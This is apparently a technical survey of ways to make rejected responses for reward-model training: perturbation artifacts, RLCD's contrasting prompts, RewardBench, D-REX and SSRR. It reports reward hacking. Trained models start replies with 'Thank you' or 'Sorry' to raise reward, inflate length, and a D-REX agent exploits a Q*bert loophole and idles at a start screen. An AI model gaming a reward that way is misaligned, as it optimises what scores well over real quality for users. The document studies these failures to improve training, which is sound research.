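# Making rejected responses by perturbing or re-prompting the model that wrote the chosen one

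## Preference pairs, reward models and perturbation artifacts

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labeled chosen (better) and one labeled rejected (worse). Developers of language models use such pairs to teach qualities that are hard to specify by rule, such as helpfulness or tact. A reward model is trained on preference pairs to give a response a numerical score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the language model more likely to write responses like the high-scoring ones. If the reward model gives high scores to bad responses, the language model learns to write more of them.

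A judge is a language model that does a similar job by reading two responses and stating which is better, usually after some written reasoning. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a typical judging prompt. It contains the user's question and both answers, with instructions to disregard their order and length and to give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. Some judges are general-purpose models, and others have been further trained on preference pairs.

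People used to supply most of the labels. A cheaper method is to produce a worse response on purpose, so that the label follows from how the pair was made and nobody has to compare the responses. A perturbation is any deliberate change to a response, prompt or instruction meant to yield a worse response. It can leave detectable traces unrelated to quality, such as a stock phrase or a change of tone halfway through. These traces are called perturbation artifacts, and a reward model can lower its training error by detecting them instead of the fault.

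### The Bradley-Terry loss

The standard reward model rests on a 1952 formula for paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so Lambert writes $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ can be any number. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the probability becomes

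$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Negative differences mirror these, so −2 gives 0.12. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label:

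$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

This loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 0.02 when it leads by 4. It never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by widening the gap.

Reward-model training is therefore logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it. Adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. Features that the two responses share also cancel out, while any difference between them can help lower the loss. The loss doesn't distinguish differences in quality from other consistent differences, so only the choice of pairs can separate them.

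### Provenance cues

The simplest way to get a good and a bad response is to take one from a good model and one from a bad model, but then the responses also differ in authorship. Responses contain many provenance cues, which are features that reveal which model wrote them. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on responses from five chat models of the 2024 generation, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified the source of new responses with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. For any two of the five models, accuracy was at least 97.2%. Shuffling the words of each response barely lowered accuracy, so word choice alone carries much of the signal. Accuracy stayed above 90% even after another model rephrased the responses.

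A classifier can find these cues, but reward models may not use them. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for signs that they do. They trained a small reward model separately on each of 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset, with each preference pair in 20 subsets and missing from 5. A pair's counterfactual memorization is the average probability of the correct label when the pair was in training, minus the average when it was not. A high value means that the model gets the pair right mainly because it has seen it. The researchers then fitted a regression to predict this value from differences between the two responses (length, emotion, politeness, compliance and which model wrote each) and facts about the users, and measured how much each group of features contributed.

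In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 models, the identity of the responding model contributed most, averaging 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the margin by which the user preferred the chosen response and 0.20 for length and complexity. The reward models favored responses from certain models, and did especially badly on unseen pairs in which a usually favored model had written the rejected response.

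These are associations, as Verhoeven and colleagues point out, and the regression accounts for only about 39% of the variation in memorization. Authorship is also somewhat informative about quality. The reward models ranked the 21 models much as the users did, so they had partly learned that better models tend to write better answers, a rule that fails when a weak model writes the better answer.

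The same study also covers the Community Alignment dataset, in which one model wrote every response, so authorship cannot matter. Preference margin came first instead, and facts about the users came second, mostly because of users with no more than a secondary education. The dataset's builders had recruited these users almost entirely in a separate second wave, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no real difference in their English or their choice of topics. So even with a single author, the reward models seem to have picked up a different trace of how the data was collected.

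### Rejected responses from the same generator

Using one model to write both the chosen and rejected responses should remove cues about which model wrote each one, and the evidence suggests that it largely does. When Sun and colleagues used their classifier to distinguish responses that one model had written under two different sampling methods, its accuracy never exceeded 59.6%, where chance is 50%.

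Two ordinary samples from one model, however, are often about equally good. A pipeline needs some way to get a worse one, and the common ways are these:

- Sample several ordinary answers and keep a wrong one. This is the unperturbed alternative. The mistake is a natural error, one that the model made while trying to answer well, but somebody or something has to recognize it as wrong: an answer key, a checking program, a majority vote.
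- Give the model contrasting prompts, alike except that one asks for a good quality and the other for its opposite or for less of it. In *Just Say What You Want* (2024), one prefix requests a response worth 10 out of 10 and the other a response worth some lower score.
- Ask for a particular fault, for instance with a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's message) that calls for subtle factual errors.
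- Have the model answer an altered instruction, close to the original but different in meaning. The result can be fluent and correct, only not an answer to what the user asked.
- Edit a finished response, either to insert a mistake (an injected error) or to lower one quality and leave the rest alone. The editor may be the same model, another model or a person, and with an outside editor some of the provenance problem comes back.

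All of these except the first treat the two responses differently in some way besides adding the intended fault. A model told to write badly might write less, exaggerate the fault, or repeat words from the instruction. An editor's sentence might not match the sentences around it. Whether these traces matter depends on how easy they are to detect compared with the fault.

### A toy calculation

Suppose that a reward model sees only two features of a response: its quality $q$, and a feature $c$ for "clean", equal to 1 if the response bears no artifact and 0 if it does. The score is

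$$r = w_q\,q + w_c\,c.$$

In every training pair, the chosen response is one unit higher in quality and free of the artifact, while the rejected response has it. Both features therefore differ by 1, and the margin (chosen score minus rejected score) is $w_q + w_c$, where $w_q$ is the weight on quality and $w_c$ is the weight on being free of the artifact. Each step of gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss changes a weight in proportion to how much its feature differs across the pair. If both weights start at zero, they receive identical updates and stay equal throughout training. If training stops when the margin reaches 4, each weight is 2.

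The model now assigns a probability of $\sigma(4) = 0.982$ to the correct ordering of each training pair. In a new pair where the worse response contains a natural error and neither response has the artifact, only quality differs, so the margin is 2 and the probability drops to $\sigma(2) = 0.881$. If the better response happens to have the artifact, the two weights cancel and the probability is 0.5.

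Quality is rarely as easy to see as an artifact, so let the same difference in quality register at a quarter of the strength. The quality feature now differs by 0.25 in each pair and the clean feature still by 1. The quality weight grows a quarter as fast, so $w_q = 0.25\,w_c$. At a total margin of 4,

$$0.25\,w_q + w_c = 1.0625\,w_c = 4,$$

which gives $w_c \approx 3.76$ and $w_q \approx 0.94$. On a natural-error pair the margin is $0.25 \times 0.94 \approx 0.24$.

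| Pair | Quality at full strength | Quality at quarter strength |
|---|---|---|
| Training pair | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Natural error, no artifact | 0.881 | 0.56 |
| Better response bears the artifact | 0.5 | 0.03 |

Training looks equally successful in both columns, but in the second the model is barely better than chance on natural errors and confidently wrong when the better response has the artifact. The weak quality signal reduces the effect of quality twice, because training gives it a small weight and that weight then multiplies a signal that is already weak. More training does not help much, and the natural-error pair reaches only about 0.62 at a total margin of 8.

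This toy linear model has features fixed in advance, while a real network learns its own, and a real dataset does not put the same artifact in every rejected response. The toy model still ranks natural-error pairs correctly, because 0.56 is above one half, but a real reward model has many other features that can easily outweigh a margin of 0.24. The general pattern does not depend on linearity. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes the same failure with flattery as the cue. A reward model trained on mostly flattering chosen responses misranks test pairs whose chosen responses are not flattering. The calculation also suggests adding pairs that differ in the artifact but not in quality. Crome, a method for training reward models, uses tie pairs of roughly this sort, labeled as equally good.

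### The response-only test

One way to check a dataset for this problem is to hide the prompt and see whether a classifier can still separate chosen from rejected responses. The idea comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. The right label depends on both sentences, so it should be hard to predict from the hypothesis alone.

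A classifier can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple word-counting classifier only the hypotheses. It labeled 67% of SNLI correctly, where always choosing the most common label scores 34%. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it got about 53%. The workers who wrote the hypotheses often used "nobody" in contradictions, or described someone "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. They often made neutral sentences by adding details, which made those sentences longer. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that a hypothesis-only model did clearly better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

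Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets by whether their crude classifier had got each example right. The best full model they tried scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested whether the patterns found in sentences by many crowd workers also appear when one language model writes them all. They gave the crowd workers' instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral and built a separate dataset from each, so that within a dataset the author stayed the same and only the kind of sentence requested changed. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis recovered the label 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the human-written sentences. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000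 contradictions. Many of the words that give away the label also appear in the instructions. Together with the 59.6% ceiling for different sampling methods, these results are good evidence that the request, not the author, produces the detectable differences, although the two studies used different texts and classifiers.

Carried over to preference pairs, the test needs careful reading. A low score does not clear a dataset. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that show up only when both parts of the input are visible. A preference dataset could hide one too, say if rejected responses repeat the prompt's wording more often. Nor does a high score convict the trained model. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports that full models often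 succeeded on edited examples that a hypothesis-only model had to fail. And preference data has a complication that language inference lacks, because some bad responses are bad on their face. A sum that does not add up is wrong whatever the question was. A classifier that sees only responses may be detecting real faults. (A tampering discriminator, a classifier for spotting altered text of the kind that comes up in work on CriticGPT, OpenAI's code-reviewing model, raises the same ambiguity.)

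*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also tests hiding the prompt, but from reward models that have already been trained, in this case to score mathematical solutions. The solving model averaged 64.4% over four benchmarks with a single attempt. Having a reward model pick the best of 16 attempts raised the average to 66.5% when it saw the question and 66.1% when it didn't, so most of the benefit remained without the question. Attaching the wrong question to a solution, or changing the numbers in the right one, disturbed the scores more than deleting the question did. *Poolwise* (2026) finds that in another set of reward models, the match between a response and its own prompt had 4 to 18 times the effect of which response it was. A mismatched prompt therefore affects reward models' scores, but they could still rank two on-topic responses, as found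 in most preference pairs, mostly by how the responses look on their own.

### RewardBench and its successors

Most of the research on perturbed pairs reports results on *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts in four categories, each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model scores the two responses separately and is correct if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing yields 50%. Chat (358 prompts) has open-ended questions and mostly clear differences between responses. Chat Hard (456) has trick questions and responses to subtly different instructions. Safety (740) tests whether the model scores refusals higher for dangerous requests but not for harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code, and reference solutions to mathematics problems with a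 model's wrong ones.

The two responses in these pairs can have different authors. One Chat subset pairs responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, and the mathematics subset pairs human-written solutions with machine-written ones. A reward model could in principle do well on either subset by recognizing the author. The best model in the original paper scored 96.9% on Chat and 76.8% on Chat Hard, where most of the pairs come from a collection designed to fool judges.

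*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduces a rival benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, reports that among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to have worse results after RLHF. RewardBench's direct successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. They cover six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties (questions with several equally good answers). Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one chosen response and three rejected ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original. Researchers still use both versions of RewardBench; *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, reports results on each.

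Malik and colleagues also mixed their methods of making rejected responses. The mathematics domain uses natural wrong answers, factuality combines natural answers with answers written under a prompt that asks for subtle errors, and focus uses altered instructions. The top reward model in their table, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, scored 98.4% on focus and 77.6% on mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model acting as a judge, scored 80.5% on focus and 89.8% on mathematics. The Skywork model may have learned to recognize responses written from altered instructions, or it may simply be good at spotting off-topic answers and weak at mathematics. These scores can't be used to separate the two explanations because the domains differ in subject as well as method.

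## RLCD: one model given opposite prompts

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation, a training method based on contrasting prompts. The researchers used a base LLaMA model from Meta, which had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Because a base model continues whatever text it is given, they gave it two copies of an unfinished dialogue ending in "Assistant:", with a short description in parentheses before the colon. One copy asked for a "harmless response" and the other for a "harmful response". The model continued both, and the continuation of the "harmless" copy became the chosen response and the other the rejected one. No person or model checked which was better.

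In the paper's example, a user has been asking how to ruin someone's reputation and now wants to accuse the person of something shameful. With the positive prompt, the model responds that this is a bad idea, that the claim is probably false, and that it could seriously affect the person's life. With the negative prompt, it tells the user to go ahead, even though nothing justifies the claim.

The researchers made such pairs for three tasks (harmless replies, helpful replies and story outlines), starting from about 40,000 prompts for each. For harmlessness, they wrote sixteen pairs of descriptions and drew one at random each time. They wrote one pair for helpfulness and three for outlines. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the response pairs to get a reward model, which the paper calls a preference model. They used its scores to train another copy of LLaMA-7B with proximal policy optimization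 (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, adding a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

RLCD ran all of this twice, once with LLaMA-7B writing the pairs and once with LLaMA-30B. Both responses in a pair came from the same model, and LLaMA-7B received the final training both times.

### Cleaner labels on easier pairs

The main alternative at the time was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model writes two responses to the same prompt and a judge, often the same model, picks the better one. When LLaMA-7B answered the reputation question twice from the plain prompt, it helped the user both times, first by proposing a tweet and then by recommending a vaguer accusation. When it judged the two, it gave the second response a 0.577 probability of being better, which was a stronger preference than it had for most pairs.

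Close pairs like this would be the most instructive if labeled correctly, but a weak judge mislabels many of them. Contrasting prompts make the two responses differ more, so the labels are more accurate but the pairs are easier.

An appendix to the paper models this trade-off mathematically. Suppose a response's true harmlessness $A$ is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean $\mu(p)$ set by the prompt $p$. An RLAIF judge estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error, also with standard deviation 1. If both responses come from the same prompt, the judge picks the better one 75% of the time. If their true values differ by at most 0.2, that falls to 52.8%.

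With contrasting prompts there is no judge, and what matters is the gap between the means, $\Delta = \mu(p_+) - \mu(p_-)$. The difference between the two responses is normal with mean $\Delta$ and variance 2, so

$$P(\text{label correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad P(\text{label correct} \mid \text{true values differ by } d) = \sigma(\Delta d),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid from the Bradley-Terry formula. A wide gap therefore improves the labels even on close pairs, because the better response is still more likely to have come from the positive prompt.

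| | One prompt, noisy judge | Contrasting prompts, Δ = 1 | Contrasting prompts, Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, all pairs | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Correct labels, true values within 0.2 | 0.528 | 0.525 | 0.574 |
| Share of pairs within 0.2 | 11% | 9% | 1% |

Yang and colleagues report the values 0.75, 0.528 and 0.574, and the other figures follow from the same assumptions. At a gap of 3, nearly every label is right, but the data contain almost no close pairs.

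The real pairs were not nearly that easy. The researchers trained a separate reward model on human labels and checked how often it agreed with the labels in their data. For RLCD, the agreement was 54% on harmlessness and 68% on helpfulness with LLaMA-7B, and 60% and 74% with LLaMA-30B. In the formula, these figures correspond to gaps of about 0.14 to 0.91, though the true gaps may be wider because the reward model makes mistakes too. But RLCD seems to have won mostly because the RLAIF judge was much worse than the theory's 75%. Its labels agreed with the separate reward model only 44% to 66% of the time.

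### Results with 7B and 30B data

Human raters compared 200 pairs of final outputs for each entry below. The paper rescales their ratings so that the two scores add up to 9 and a tie is 4.5 each. Context distillation, the other baseline, is ordinary fine-tuning on only the responses to the positive prompt.

| Pairs written by | RLCD compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
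| LLaMA-7B | RLAIF | 5.62 / 3.38 | 5.88 / 3.12 | 5.97 / 3.03 |
| LLaMA-7B | Context distillation | 4.51 / 4.49 | 5.73 / 3.27 | 5.67 / 3.33 |
| LLaMA-30B | RLAIF | 4.71 / 4.29 | 4.51 / 4.49 | 4.76 / 4.24 |
| LLaMA-30B | Context distillation | 4.80 / 4.20 | 5.72 / 3.28 | 5.78 / 3.22 |

With 7B data, RLCD clearly beat RLAIF on all three tasks. With 30B data, its lead was small, and it had no lead on helpfulness. GPT-4 judged 1,000 examples per comparison and even preferred the RLAIF outlines 64% of the time, but it agreed with the human raters on only 59% of the outline pairs that both judged.

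The wording of the positive prompt does not explain the 7B result. When the researchers gave RLAIF the positive prompt for both of its samples, GPT-4 still preferred RLCD 81% of the time on harmlessness and 90% on helpfulness. The contrast between the prompts therefore mattered, but on harmlessness with 7B data, the human raters saw practically no difference between RLCD and context distillation, which uses no negative prompt.

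RLCD's lead over RLAIF shrank with the larger model because that model judged responses well enough that knowing which prompt produced each one was no longer much of an advantage. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that kept RLCD's responses but had the model label each pair, instead of labeling them by prompt. On helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the version trained with prompt-based labels 86% of the time with LLaMA-7B, but 47% of the time with LLaMA-30B.

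The reward models' accuracy on 2,000 human-labeled pairs for each task fits this account:

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, 7B data | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| RLCD, 7B data | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| RLAIF, 30B data | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| RLCD, 30B data | 55.9% | 66.7% |

Longer answers may account for some of RLCD's lead in helpfulness. On helpfulness with 7B data, the RLCD model's answers averaged 118 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the RLAIF model's only 35. With 30B data the averages were 108 and 85, and the difference in ratings shrank along with the difference in length. RLCD's answers were about three times as long as context distillation's at both scales, and its lead in helpfulness over that method also stayed the same. Raters may have had good reason to prefer fuller answers, and length can't explain everything, because on harmlessness RLCD only tied with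 context distillation despite writing more than twice as much. Still, the ratings alone don't show how much of the improvement was in something other than length.

The prompts may also have been wrong for the larger model. The appendix recommends a weaker contrast as models improve, but the researchers used the same prompts for LLaMA-30B as for LLaMA-7B.

These results are from 2023, on models far weaker than current ones, and later comparisons are mixed. RLCD kept its advantage when *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with PaLM 2-L, a much more capable Google model, as the generator. All four reward models tested did better on all three datasets when trained only on RLCD pairs than when trained only on RLAIF pairs. With the smallest Gemini model, for instance, accuracy on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, was 73.4% for RLCD, 62.9% for RLAIF and 79.7%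 for the original labels.

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, argue that RLCD's responses are unlike those a reward model will score during reinforcement learning, when prompts don't ask for bad answers. Their method samples 64 ordinary responses and keeps the best and the worst according to an existing preference model. They found that it improved reward models more than RLCD did, while Shen and colleagues found RLCD slightly better than West-of-N. The two teams used different setups, and each was promoting a method of its own.

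### Matching the wording of the prompts

Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing contrasting prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the desired quality, and the two should otherwise look as similar as possible so that the responses don't differ in unintended ways. They advise putting more effort into similarity than into making the contrast strong, since even small hints had large effects. The similarity rule is an early defense against perturbation artifacts, though they don't use that term.

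They didn't follow it strictly. To sharpen the contrast, they also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns, so a prompt ending in a request for a helpful reply presented all previous replies as unhelpful. The outline prompts differed even more. One negative version opened by calling the premise difficult and offering an outline on a slightly different topic.

Even a perfect match only controls the prompts, however. The word "harmful" can change the tone of a response, its length, or whether it contains a refusal, and all of these then differ across the pair in a consistent direction. The theory in the appendix leaves this out, because its responses vary in only one quality. A formula from Shen and colleagues helps here. Leaving aside terms for the labels, they show that training on RLCD pairs amounts to training on ordinary pairs from the same model with each pair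 weighted by

$$\beta = \frac{P(y_c \mid x, I_+)\;P(y_r \mid x, I_-)}{P(y_c \mid x)\;P(y_r \mid x)},$$

where $I_+$ and $I_-$ are the positive and negative instructions. If the negative instruction makes some rejected response ten times as likely as it would be under the plain prompt, that response counts ten times as much. The weight is the same whether the response became likelier because it is harmful or because it has a certain turn of phrase.

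The paper reports several signs of such side effects. In early experiments the descriptions often mentioned politeness, and the trained model quickly learned to start most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", which raised its reward. The researchers removed many of those mentions. They note that the habit makes replies a little less harmful, so it isn't purely an artifact, but it is clearly not what they wanted the model to learn.

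The RLCD paper also tested descriptions that mentioned only harm, such as "harmless response" and "harmful response" or "ethical response" and "unethical response". These are the most closely matched prompts in the paper. The resulting model often gave irrelevant replies, but GPT-4 still rated it less harmful than the untrained model 81% of the time. Matching the prompts closely could not prevent the irrelevant replies, because the prompts asked only for harmlessness and an irrelevant reply is harmless.

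Responses can also repeat words from the instruction. In one of the sample pairs, LLaMA-30B's rejected reply to a question about vandalizing a mailbox scolds the user for "unethical, immoral, illegal desires". One of the sixteen negative descriptions contains the phrase "illegal, unethical, immoral response". The paper doesn't state which description the model was given for that reply, but the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to give low scores to replies that talk about illegality, including replies that rightly object to it.

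The RLCD reward models' low accuracy on harmlessness is another reason for doubt. They agreed with human labels on 52.4% and 55.9% of pairs, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. In *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a reward model trained on human harmlessness labels reached 68%. Yet human raters found the model trained with RLCD's 7B data clearly less harmful than the original LLaMA, by 5.44 to 3.56. Perhaps the reward model had learned a crude preference, such as one for refusals, which was enough to improve a model that complies with almost any request. The low accuracy could also come from noisy labels, or from the three of the sixteen positive descriptions that also asked for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

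### Length in the helpfulness pairs

Singhal and colleagues looked more closely at one possible artifact, response length, using the helpfulness pairs released with RLCD. The chosen response was longer in 63.1% of the pairs. The reward model they trained on this data strongly favored longer responses. When it scored eight responses to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with length.

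Singhal and colleagues then removed pairs until chosen responses were longer as often as they were shorter, and by similar amounts. On two datasets labeled by people, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13 and from 0.55 to −0.09. On the RLCD pairs it fell only to 0.62. They suspect that reward models rely too much on a small set of easy examples. Another possibility is that the phrase "giving a helpful response" produces a fuller style of answer, which the reward model can detect in pairs of equal length and which correlates with length elsewhere.

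Reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward model raised the average output from 59 to 94 tokens, and only about 27% of the gain in reward remained among outputs of similar length. When a simple formula that rewarded closeness to a target length replaced the reward model, a panel of AI judges preferred the result to the starting model 64% of the time, compared with 63% for the real reward model. The judges weren't simply choosing longer answers, though, because the longest of eight samples from the starting model was even longer but won only 52% of the time.

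The same reward model was right on 80% of held-out RLCD pairs, while the reward models in the original paper were right on 64% to 67% of human-labeled helpfulness pairs. A gap like this would appear if the model had partly learned to tell the prompts apart, but also if RLCD pairs were simply easier, as they are meant to be.

### Contrasting prompts in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers kept the opposed prompts but often added a check that the prompt had worked. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argued that a positive prompt doesn't guarantee the better response, and added a score from the model itself. In *Persona Matters* (2026), a model answers 20 questions under system prompts that encourage a trait or its opposite, and a response stays in the data only if GPT-4.1-mini scores it at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the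 trait and for coherence. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a similar procedure for 240 traits.

Both of these projects look for a direction that represents the trait, instead of training a reward model. They average the model's internal activations over each set of responses and subtract one average from the other. Averaging removes accidental differences between responses, but if a negative prompt always makes the model curt, the direction will include curtness. The judge's filter doesn't prevent this, because it only removes failed responses.

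*Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025) changes the labels instead. It uses each pair of responses twice, with different system prompts, and swaps which response is chosen and which is rejected. A classifier that saw only the responses would be right exactly half the time, so no artifact is consistently preferred. The trained model could still learn to match an artifact to a system prompt, which is a less damaging mistake. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) goes further by rejecting neither answer. It trains a model to give both, each under its own stated preference.

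Other projects have dropped the negative prompt. In *Open Character Training* (2025), a large model, GLM 4.5 Air, writes the chosen responses under a system prompt that lists desired character traits, and the smaller model being trained writes the rejected ones. Using two models brings back cues to which model wrote each response. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) avoids this by using the same weights with and without such a prompt, and trains the unprompted model to imitate the prompted one, with no rejected responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives some theoretical support for paying less attention to rejected responses. It studies direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and concludes that the quality of the chosen responses limits the result, while the quality of the rejected ones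 often matters less as long as the two differ.

Recent work on mathematical reasoning makes the strictest use of matched prompts, and the model no longer writes anything under a negative prompt. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RLCSD*, started from a method in which a model solves a problem and then rereads its own solution with a correct worked solution added to the prompt. Tokens that become more probable on rereading get more credit. The added solution was meant to convey correctness, but they found that it changed the log-probability of style tokens such as "Wait" and "Therefore" by an average of 0.263, about three times the average change of 0.083 for numbers and mathematical symbols.

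To fix this, they have the model reread its solution a second time with a wrong worked solution in the same template, which even labels the wrong answer as correct, and subtract one result from the other. Style changes common to both readings then largely cancel, and the tokens with the largest remaining signal more often carry mathematical content. *SIPO* (Yue, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction, but where a reference answer exists, it puts only the correct or incorrect final answer into the prompt. Its model averaged 59.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training on whether the final answer was right. This version is also less prone to artifacts, because a full wrong solution may differ from a correct one in style as well as content, and subtraction can't remove a difference that appears in only one of the readings.

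## Responses made worse by degrees

RLCD's prompts produce two levels of quality, good and bad. Other methods produce a series of levels, or let the developer set how much worse the rejected response should be. A series yields more pairs from each prompt, and the responses in some pairs can be close in quality. The labels are right only if every step down the series lowers quality.

### D-REX: ranking by noise level

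The idea comes from robotics. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, wanted robots and game-playing programs to outperform the demonstrations they learn from, which plain imitation rarely achieves. Their method, Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), has five steps:

1. Train a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to imitate the demonstrations.
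2. Run this cloned policy many times, replacing each action with a random one with probability ε. Repeat for several values of ε between 0 and 1.
3. For any two runs with different noise levels, label the less noisy run as better.
4. Train a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, where a run's score is the sum of the scores of the states it passes through.
5. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning to maximize that reward.

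For seven Atari games, the researchers used five noise levels, with 20 runs at each. For two simulated robots, they used 20 levels, with five runs at each. The same cloned policy produced every run, so the ranking couldn't be inferred from which policy produced a run.

The method assumes that more noise means worse performance. Suppose the cloned policy picks the best action with probability β, noise replaces its choice with a random action with probability ε, and a random action is almost never the best. The chance of a mistake at each step is then 1 − β(1 − ε), which rises steadily from 1 − β without noise to 1 when every action is random. More mistakes don't always mean a lower score, so Brown and colleagues also measured the true scores, which fell almost steadily as they added noise.

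The final policies beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, all except Pong. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the policy averaged 973 points, compared with 188 for the demonstration. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it averaged 2,072, compared with 1,168 for the best demonstration. These results somewhat overstate typical performance, because they come from the best of three training runs, and on one game, Q\*bert, the policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

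A reward model could also do well on many Atari games by rewarding survival. To test this, the researchers trained policies on a reward of 1 for every time step survived. D-REX did better than these policies on every game except Pong, and the survival reward failed completely on Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can last indefinitely by doing nothing. But policies trained on the survival reward beat the best demonstration on three of the seven games, so the same cue may explain part of D-REX's success on those three.

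The researchers had to correct for this cue. Some early reward models gave a small reward for staying alive, and the new policy sometimes stayed at the start screen to accumulate it. The researchers therefore added four runs per game in which the agent did nothing, and ranked them last. On the robot tasks, they also discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which made training more stable but removed the closest comparisons.

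### Evenly spaced scores for uneven steps

D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but ignores the distances between them. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show what follows for three runs with scores $r_1 > r_2 > r_3$. Hold the top and bottom scores fixed. The middle score then appears in two terms of the loss,

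$$-\log\sigma(r_1 - r_2) - \log\sigma(r_2 - r_3),$$

and their sum is smallest when the two gaps are equal, so $r_2 = (r_1 + r_3)/2$. Runs with 0%, 1% and 100% noise therefore get the same scores as runs with 0%, 50% and 100%, although 1% noise probably does little harm.

In ten simulated environments, performance followed an S-shaped curve as noise increased, and the curve's shape varied with the environment. A fitted sigmoid explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption.

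Their fix, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), estimates this curve. It begins with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a policy and a rough reward function together from the demonstrations. The researchers add noise to the policy, score the noisy runs with the rough reward function, and fit a sigmoid to the scores across noise levels. They then train a new reward model to predict the curve's value at each run's noise level, rather than only which run is better. They also use a variant called Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise during the first stage to make the rough reward function more reliable on bad behavior.

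The table gives the correlation between learned and true reward for each combination of runs and training method.

| Task | Cloned runs, D-REX | Cloned runs, SSRR | Noisy-AIRL runs, D-REX | Noisy-AIRL runs, SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

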